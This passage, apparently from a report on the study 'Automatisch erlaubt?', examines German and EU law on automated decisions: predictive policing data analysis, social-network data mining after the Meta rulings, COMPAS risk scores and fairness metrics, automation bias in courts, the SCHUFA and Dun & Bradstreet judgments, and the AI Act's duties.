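| Analysis that reveals no more than slow manual work would, or that only finds dangerous places without producing personal information | No extra requirement | Purpose limitation alone may be enough |

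The last row supports the study's distinction between places and people. The court also judged the laws by what they permitted, not by what the police were actually doing. Because their wording allowed self-learning systems and forecasts of how dangerous a person is, it did not matter that the technology for unlimited analysis was not yet available. A state that does not want personal risk scores therefore has to exclude them in the statute.

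### The AI Act's ban and the new police laws

One of the first bans under the AI Act, in Article 5, prohibits using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, the risk that a person will commit a crime. AI may still support a human assessment that is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity.

A score for everyone ever arrested would probably fall under the ban to the extent that it predicted offending. The ban does not cover predictions of who will become a victim, which were part of Chicago's score, or ordinary forecasts about places. The word "solely" causes the same difficulty as in Article 22 of the GDPR, because the police can argue that another fact contributed to the result.

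Palantir-type software usually counts as high-risk under the Act, according to Pfeffer (2026) in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, but the duties for such systems have been postponed and do not apply yet. The 2023 ruling, which demanded better laws but did not reject data analysis as such, has led to a wave of federal and state legislation. Bäuerle reports constitutional complaints against two of the new laws. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a civil liberties organisation, has challenged Bavaria's. In a case on Hesse's reformed law, the Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers, submitted its opinion to the court as *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026). It addresses the law's openness to different methods, its vague wording and the difficulty of auditing the software.

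Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislators make so little use of the limits that the court described, above all limits on the data that go into the analysis. The police can merge their files into a permanent pool that includes data on victims, witnesses and bystanders. Jonas Botta, who co-wrote "Automatisch erlaubt?", considers this a serious intrusion even before the first search. In *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* (2026), he also considers the laws unconstitutional because they set neither conditions nor time limits for storage.

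The federal government wants similar powers. In *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, Brüning (2026) criticises its draft for criminal investigations for setting the thresholds too low and not requiring a judge to approve the analysis. Rohrbach (2026) argues in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* that further drafts, for the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police, leave questions about discrimination, human control and legal remedies unanswered. The federal powers were still being planned on 20 October 2026, according to the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026).

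A separate reform of the Federal Police Act passed the Bundestag and won the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the states, in September 2026, according to the Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026). The bill provided for live facial recognition and the use of AI, according to taz's *Bundestag beschließt Live-Gesichtserkennung* (2026).

### What companies learn from social networks

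In 2018 the public learned how the British firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data from Facebook. About 270,000 users had taken a personality test in an app called "thisisyourdigitallife". The app collected data from their profiles and those of their friends, 87 million people in all. Cambridge Analytica passed personal profiles to political clients who wanted to target voters.

Lenders use online traces to judge whether someone will repay a loan. The Hamburg start-up Kreditech drew on data from social networks, online marketplaces and mobile devices. In Kenya, the app Tala lends small sums to people who would otherwise lack access to banks, but borrowers must share much of their phone data and mobile payment history. Lenders can even use spelling mistakes in an application form to predict repayment.

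A company can collect such data itself with a crawler, a program that searches the web automatically. It can also get the data through the network, for example with an app, a shared login or a partnership. It needs a legal basis under the GDPR unless it only wants anonymous statistics, such as on a product's popularity.

The user's contract with the network does not normally allow the network to pass data on. It allows only the data processing needed to provide what the network owes the user, regardless of what the network has promised its business partners. The user can consent to the transfer, but only if the request is clear and not hidden in the terms of use.

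Without consent, a company can rely on a legitimate interest, which may be purely economic. Martini and colleagues interpret this ground broadly. The GDPR excludes it only where the person's interests outweigh the company's, so the company can still rely on it if the interests weigh equally. They also cite the Article 9 exception for sensitive data that a person has "manifestly made public". If this applies to health data, they argue, it must apply all the more to ordinary data. They consider data public if anyone can freely retrieve them, even if the person did not intend that. Someone who praises a hotel's racing bikes in a public Facebook post must therefore accept that a travel company infers an interest in cycling.

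Posts shared with a restricted audience have more protection. An accident insurer may not raise a premium because of paragliding photos that a customer shared only with friends. A home insurer may not join a closed group of barbecue fans under a false name and then withhold a discount because of what it reads there. If a food bank volunteer posts a photo of people collecting food, a bank cannot treat the photo as published by those people themselves. A company also may not combine public sources into a comprehensive personality profile, and it must in principle tell people where it found their data.

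The chapter is less clear about posts that every registered user of a network such as LinkedIn can see. It takes a login requirement as a sign that users expect some confidentiality, but it also says companies may analyse posts addressed to an unlimited audience.

### The Court of Justice's stricter reading

In July 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, a case about Meta combining Facebook data with data from other websites and apps. It held that users do not manifestly make data public by visiting a website. Clicking a "like" button or entering information manifestly makes the data public only if the user has deliberately chosen, with full knowledge of the settings, to make it accessible to an unlimited number of people. This contradicts the study's view that only actual accessibility counts. A profile that is public only because the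 user never changed the default setting would not meet the Court's standard.

The Court was also stricter about the other legal grounds. It doubted that a network needs to personalise content to fulfil its contract. It held that users of a free network cannot reasonably expect personalised advertising without their consent, so Meta's interest in advertising did not prevail. The case concerned the network itself, not an outside company reading public posts, but the same provisions apply to both.

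The activist Max Schrems mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. In *Schrems v Meta* (October 2024), the EU Court of Justice held that even if he had made this fact public, Meta could not use other data about his sexual orientation from outside websites and apps for advertising. It also ruled that a social network may not use all the data it holds for advertising without limits on time or type. The judgment supports the study's rejection of comprehensive profiles.

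Other decisions are closer to the reading of legitimate interest in "Automatisch erlaubt?". On the same day as *Schrems*, the Court confirmed in a case about a Dutch tennis association that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate, provided the processing is strictly necessary and the person's interests do not outweigh it. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused, in urgent proceedings, to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts. It accepted Meta's legitimate interest, partly because users could object. Companies may therefore still use public posts without consent in some cases, but the fact that a post is public is not enough on its own.

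### Proposals for social networks

Martini and colleagues considered obliging networks to offer a paid version without advertising or data collection. They rejected the view that the GDPR already requires this. They doubted that many people would buy the paid version. They also feared that privacy would become a privilege of the better-off, so they called for reduced prices for minors and people on low incomes.

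The 2023 Meta ruling brings the law closer to that view. If users refuse processing that the contract does not require, the network must offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Meta introduced an ad-free subscription in November 2023. In April 2025 the European Commission fined the company 200 million euros under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's 2022 law on the largest platforms. Meta had not offered users who refused consent an equivalent version with less personalised advertising.

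The authors were also wary of paying users for their data, because payment would encourage people to sell their privacy. Rough estimates put the value of a European Facebook profile at about 50 euros a year. They preferred that the state tax income from trading in personal data more heavily than other business income and require companies to disclose their data flows and trading partners. They also wanted users to be able to see the profiles and predictions about them. The chapter does not explain how tax authorities would separate this income from ordinary advertising revenue.

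Finally, "Automatisch erlaubt?" proposes extending the GDPR's right to data portability, which lets people take their data to another provider. This right had done little to weaken Facebook, because a new network is of little use to people whose friends are still on the old one. The paper therefore suggests letting users contact people on other networks, as telephone customers can. The Digital Markets Act has since required the largest messaging services to connect with competitors on request, but it does not require this of social networks.

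## Risk scores in criminal courts and the gap on decision support

A wrong risk score does the most harm when a court uses it to help decide whether someone goes to prison. US courts have used such scores for years. In the study's fourth case, Martini and Nink ask whether German judges could use COMPAS, the best-known system. The answer depends on how far a judge can rely on software and still make the decision.

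### COMPAS and its questionnaire

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend and gives a score from 1 to 10. Its maker, Northpointe, now trades as equivant. Scores up to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high, according to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* by the US investigative newsroom ProPublica. The score informs decisions on detention before trial (remand), sentence length and early release.

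According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the scores come from 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. They cover childhood, family, friends, neighbourhood, money, moral views and drug use. Martini and colleagues object that a German court could not consider many of these points, such as whether a defendant's parents have convictions or are divorced. German criminal law punishes people for their own guilt, not for family circumstances they did not choose.

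The software's maker, equivant, disputes this description. According to its *Official Response to Science Advances*, the risk assessment has only six inputs, and most of the 137 items serve a separate assessment of the defendant's needs. If so, a parental divorce may not affect the risk score. But defendants cannot check this, because the company keeps the exact calculation secret. It told ProPublica only that the formula includes factors such as education and whether the defendant has a job.

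The software is also not very accurate. ProPublica tested it on defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that it ranked two people's risk in the right order 63.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Northpointe's own study had reported 68 per cent, short of the 70 per cent the company described as satisfactory. The German study also cites an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid in which laypeople with less information did almost as well. In its response, equivant treated the similar results as confirmation that COMPAS works, but they do not show what a court gains from using it.

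### Two incompatible measures of fairness

The best-known dispute about COMPAS concerns race. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the software gave a medium or high score to 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the software treated black defendants unfairly. Northpointe replied that black and white defendants in the same risk category were about equally likely to reoffend. ProPublica's own figures support this, since 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants with a medium or high score reoffended.

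Both sides can be right, as an example with two groups of 100 people shows. In each group, 60 per cent of the people the software flags reoffend, and it flags 60 per cent of all reoffenders. The only difference is that 50 people reoffend in group A and 20 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 30 | 12 |
| All people flagged | 50 | 20 |
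| People flagged who do not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| All people who do not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 20 of 50, or 40 per cent | 8 of 80, or 10 per cent |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, yet a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to receive one. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general rule:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

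Here FPR is the false positive rate, *p* the share of the group that reoffends, PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR the share of reoffenders whom the software misses. If *p* differs between two groups but PPV is the same, the groups cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR. Better programming cannot remove this conflict unless it makes the predictions perfect.

In the Broward data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), an error in constructing this dataset raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent, though it barely changed the false positive rates. "Reoffending" meant a new arrest, so differences in policing could explain part of the gap between the groups.

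Which measure matters more depends on the consequences of a high score. A higher false positive rate in one group means that more harmless people in that group are punished more harshly if a high score increases the penalty, though the same people may benefit if it leads to help instead. Chouldechova therefore treats fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Martini and colleagues also see it as partly a matter of perspective. They insist that software must not use characteristics that a human judge may not consider, either directly or through proxy variables. They do not say which measure of fairness German courts should adopt, although someone would have to choose one before approving such a system.

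### The constitutional argument for a human judge

Human judges are inconsistent too. German criminal courts tend to be more lenient in the north and in Baden-Württemberg, and harsher in Upper Bavaria and southern Hesse. Software could make decisions more consistent. Martini and colleagues take this advantage seriously, but conclude that the Basic Law does not allow a machine to be a judge.

Martini and Nink begin with Article 92, which entrusts judicial power to "the judges", and Article 97, which makes them independent and subject only to the law. Article 97 also mentions a judge's will, term of office and retirement, which make sense only for a human being. They anticipate the objection that nobody in 1949 had any other kind of judge in mind, and maintain that the wording expresses a deliberate commitment to human judges.

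The purpose of a hearing provides a stronger argument. Article 103 of the Basic Law guarantees everyone a hearing in court, so the court must take in and weigh what they say. "Automatisch erlaubt?" argues that only a person capable of empathy can grasp what a judgment will do to someone's life. Article 104 also reserves decisions on imprisonment for a judge. A law that obliged judges to adopt a program's suggestions would therefore be unconstitutional, even if a human signed every judgment.

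### The argument from what software cannot do

Because constitutions can change, "Automatisch erlaubt?" also considers whether Germany could allow automated judges in future. Here it makes a technological argument, that legal analysis is mostly the analysis of language and that software cannot reliably understand language in context, read between the lines or deal with cases far from those it already knows. It predicts that these limits will remain for the foreseeable future. The paper mentions a program that found errors in contract clauses with 94 per cent accuracy in 26 seconds, while 20 US lawyers averaged 85 per cent in 92 minutes, but it describes such products as tools for searching and sorting documents.

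That assessment is out of date. In 2026 general-purpose language models can read long case files, compare conflicting statements and draft a reasoned judgment on facts that no programmer foresaw. Martini and colleagues noted that a program without a suitable rule or training would initially give a ruling of the Federal Court of Justice the same weight as an anonymous blog post. Current models easily distinguish the two. They can still invent a precedent or misstate a fact without any sign of doubt, and they can use only the material they receive. These are good reasons to check their work, but they no longer show that software cannot do legal reasoning.

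The constitutional argument still holds after this change, because it concerns who may exercise judicial power, not who reasons best, but the prediction about the future no longer does. If technology no longer rules out automated judges, the question is whether parliament could amend the Basic Law to allow them, or whether its unamendable core, which includes human dignity, forbids that. "Automatisch erlaubt?" mentions this core but does not examine whether it requires a human judge.

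### Remand, sentence length and early release

German judges already make forecasts, for example when deciding whether to suspend a prison sentence. The law does not forbid them to use software as an aid. Martini and colleagues compare the software's suggestion to the opinion of a colleague or trainee, which the judge may reject and must not trust blindly. The software can contribute more to some of the three COMPAS decisions than to others.

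| Decision | Where software could help | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Remand | Grounds for detention, such as a risk of flight | Strong suspicion and proportionality |
| Sentence length | Finding comparable cases | The degree of guilt |
| Early release | Comparing the offence and living conditions with other cases | The prisoner's personality and the likely effects of release |

To order remand, a German judge needs both a strong suspicion that the person committed the offence and a ground for detention. The grounds include flight, the risk of flight and the risk of interference with evidence. The risk of reoffending counts only for certain serious offences, so the main COMPAS score, which predicts reoffending, would often be irrelevant. The system also predicts failure to appear in court, which is closer to what the judge has to assess, but ProPublica did not analyse that score.

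The study rules out using software to assess suspicion because the judge must evaluate all the evidence gathered so far. Like the study's earlier argument from technology, this reasoning depends partly on what software could do in 2020, so it has become outdated in the same way.

Sentence length is different because a German sentence depends first on the offender's guilt for a past act, while COMPAS predicts future behaviour. Guilt has no unit of measurement, and lawyers disagree about the purpose of punishment. Those who stress retribution look mainly at the act and its consequences, while those who want to prevent reoffending look at the offender's circumstances. A program would need fixed weights for these factors, and parliament has not set any. Martini and colleagues therefore consider COMPAS inadmissible for sentencing. They see somewhat more scope for software in property crime, where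 the financial loss is an important sign of how serious the offence was.

To grant early release, a court must forecast a realistic chance, though not a certainty, that the prisoner will stay out of trouble. It considers the prisoner's personality, past, offence, conduct in prison and living conditions, as well as the likely effects of release. Most of these criteria are too broad for software or need a psychologist's report. There is also a danger that a risk class becomes a lasting label. A Swiss system called ROS sorts offenders into three risk classes to guide probation work, and the class generally stays the same throughout the sentence, however the person develops. Yet only about 25 per cent of those in the highest class reoffended.

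Even for remand and early release, German courts could not use COMPAS as it stands. Its secrecy conflicts with the duty to make state decisions understandable. Police or probation officers also conduct the COMPAS interview outside the courtroom, but a German trial court must base its judgment on what it hears at trial.

### Automation bias and the proposed safeguards

A judge who is free to reject a score may still follow it routinely. This automation bias is well known from medicine and aviation, and Martini and colleagues cite experiments that found it in legal work. They also describe what they call a Pontius Pilate effect, in which the judge uses the program's apparent objectivity to disclaim responsibility. In Idaho, a health authority defended software that had halved support for severely ill people, and it treated the program as a trade secret. Years later, a court case revealed a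 simple spreadsheet error.

The problem is hard to avoid because software saves time only if judges rely on it to some extent. The chapter proposes four safeguards.

1. The system must tell the judge which criteria it uses, how often it is wrong and how certain the present result is. It should also point out gaps in its data.
2. In sensitive cases, a judge who follows the suggestion may have to give reasons, and in particular say whether the software has missed anything about the individual.
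3. The defence must be able to test the result and obtain the information needed to do so, just as a driver can challenge a speed measurement.
4. A public body should examine and approve the system before courts use it.

Judges cannot question the program's developers in every case as they would an expert witness, so the program itself has to provide the information they need. They do not need to read its source code.

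The duty to give reasons would counter the pressure on judges to protect themselves by following the score. A judge will face criticism if someone they release despite a high score commits a crime, but will probably never find out if someone they detain is harmless.

The model for official approval is Germany's national metrology institute, which tests types of speed camera so that a court can rely on a measurement unless someone raises a specific objection. Risk scores are harder to test, because nobody can check one defendant's 70 per cent risk against a true value the way an inspector can check a camera against a car's true speed. A score's accuracy can also change with the population and over time, so a single approval would not be enough. Martini and colleagues call for continuous monitoring of learning systems.

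### The gap in the GDPR

The GDPR lacks clear rules for software that prepares a human decision. This problem recurs throughout the study, and COMPAS is an extreme case of it. Martini and colleagues want the EU to close the gap soon, since Germany has little room to do so itself.

The foundation had published a similar assessment two years earlier. In *Was bringt die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung für automatisierte Entscheidungssysteme?*, Dreyer and Schulz (2018) point out that a human signature is not enough to avoid Article 22, because the signer must have a real opportunity to decide differently. But they doubt that the rule can deal with the many situations in which people consciously or unconsciously follow a recommendation without questioning it.

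Dreyer and Schulz propose remedies that go beyond reforming the GDPR. They argue that data protection law mainly protects individuals and offers little help when a system disadvantages a whole group. No single defendant, for example, could have discovered the racial difference in COMPAS errors from their own score. Dreyer and Schulz therefore suggest wider impact assessments, outside audits under rules that protect trade secrets, and instruments from consumer and competition law.

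The GDPR reform that "Automatisch erlaubt?" calls for is poorly suited to the paper's own courtroom example, because much of the data processing in criminal justice falls under the EU directive on police data instead. A better Article 22 would therefore not necessarily bind a German criminal court.

### SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) narrowed the gap in December 2023 with *OQ v Land Hessen*, a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to pay their debts. SCHUFA sells the score, and a bank decides on the loan. On a narrow reading, neither step fell under Article 22, because the agency made no decision and the bank's decision was not fully automated. Dreyer and Schulz had assumed that the article did not apply if someone other than the system's user processed the data.

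The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains that the involvement of bank staff did not change this. The referring German court still had to examine whether the Federal Data Protection Act contained a valid exception, according to the law firm Heuking's *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (2023).

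The ruling makes automation bias legally relevant because Article 22 can apply even when a human is involved, if that person relies too strongly on the software's result. If an adviser confirms nearly every warning from a program like eAdvisor, the university could no longer assume that Article 22 doesn't apply. The test is imprecise because the Court set no percentage, and a high rate of agreement may only mean that careful people reached the same conclusion as the software. The ruling also leaves the original gap open where humans give the result some weight but not decisive weight.

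In February 2025 the CJEU clarified what people can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer is entitled to an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

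Handing over an algorithm does not meet this duty. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports that it may be more useful to tell people how much different data would have changed the result. For example, a customer might learn that the company would have accepted them with one fewer unpaid bill. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. This would be a workable way to deal with the secrecy of COMPAS. But the right to such an explanation depends on Article 22, so it does not cover ordinary decision support.

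### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act addresses decision support directly. Its list of high-risk systems includes AI that helps judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The list excludes purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments. According to the preamble, AI may support judges but not replace them, which matches the study's conclusion.

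Several duties in the AI Act resemble the safeguards proposed in 2020. Under Article 13, makers of high-risk systems must inform users about accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires them to design the systems so that a human can understand, disregard or override the output, and it names automation bias. Before using most of these systems, public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights, including those on groups. This comes closer to what Dreyer and Schulz wanted than anything in the GDPR.

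Article 86 matters most for the gap because it applies even when a decision is not fully automated. People can demand an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system's output if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

The Act still falls short of the study's demands. It does not require judges to give special reasons for following a suggestion, and it gives the defence no general right to test the software. Makers of AI for courts can usually certify their own compliance, without the public approval that Martini and Nink wanted. These duties do not cover simple rule-based programs or systems outside the high-risk list, and most of them will not apply until December 2027.

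Article 22 itself has not changed. The Commission's pending proposal mainly concerns when full automation is allowed. It would, for instance, let companies use the exception for contracts even if a human could have made the decision. The proposal adds no rules for software that advises a human, although Martini and his co-authors had asked the EU to act on this.
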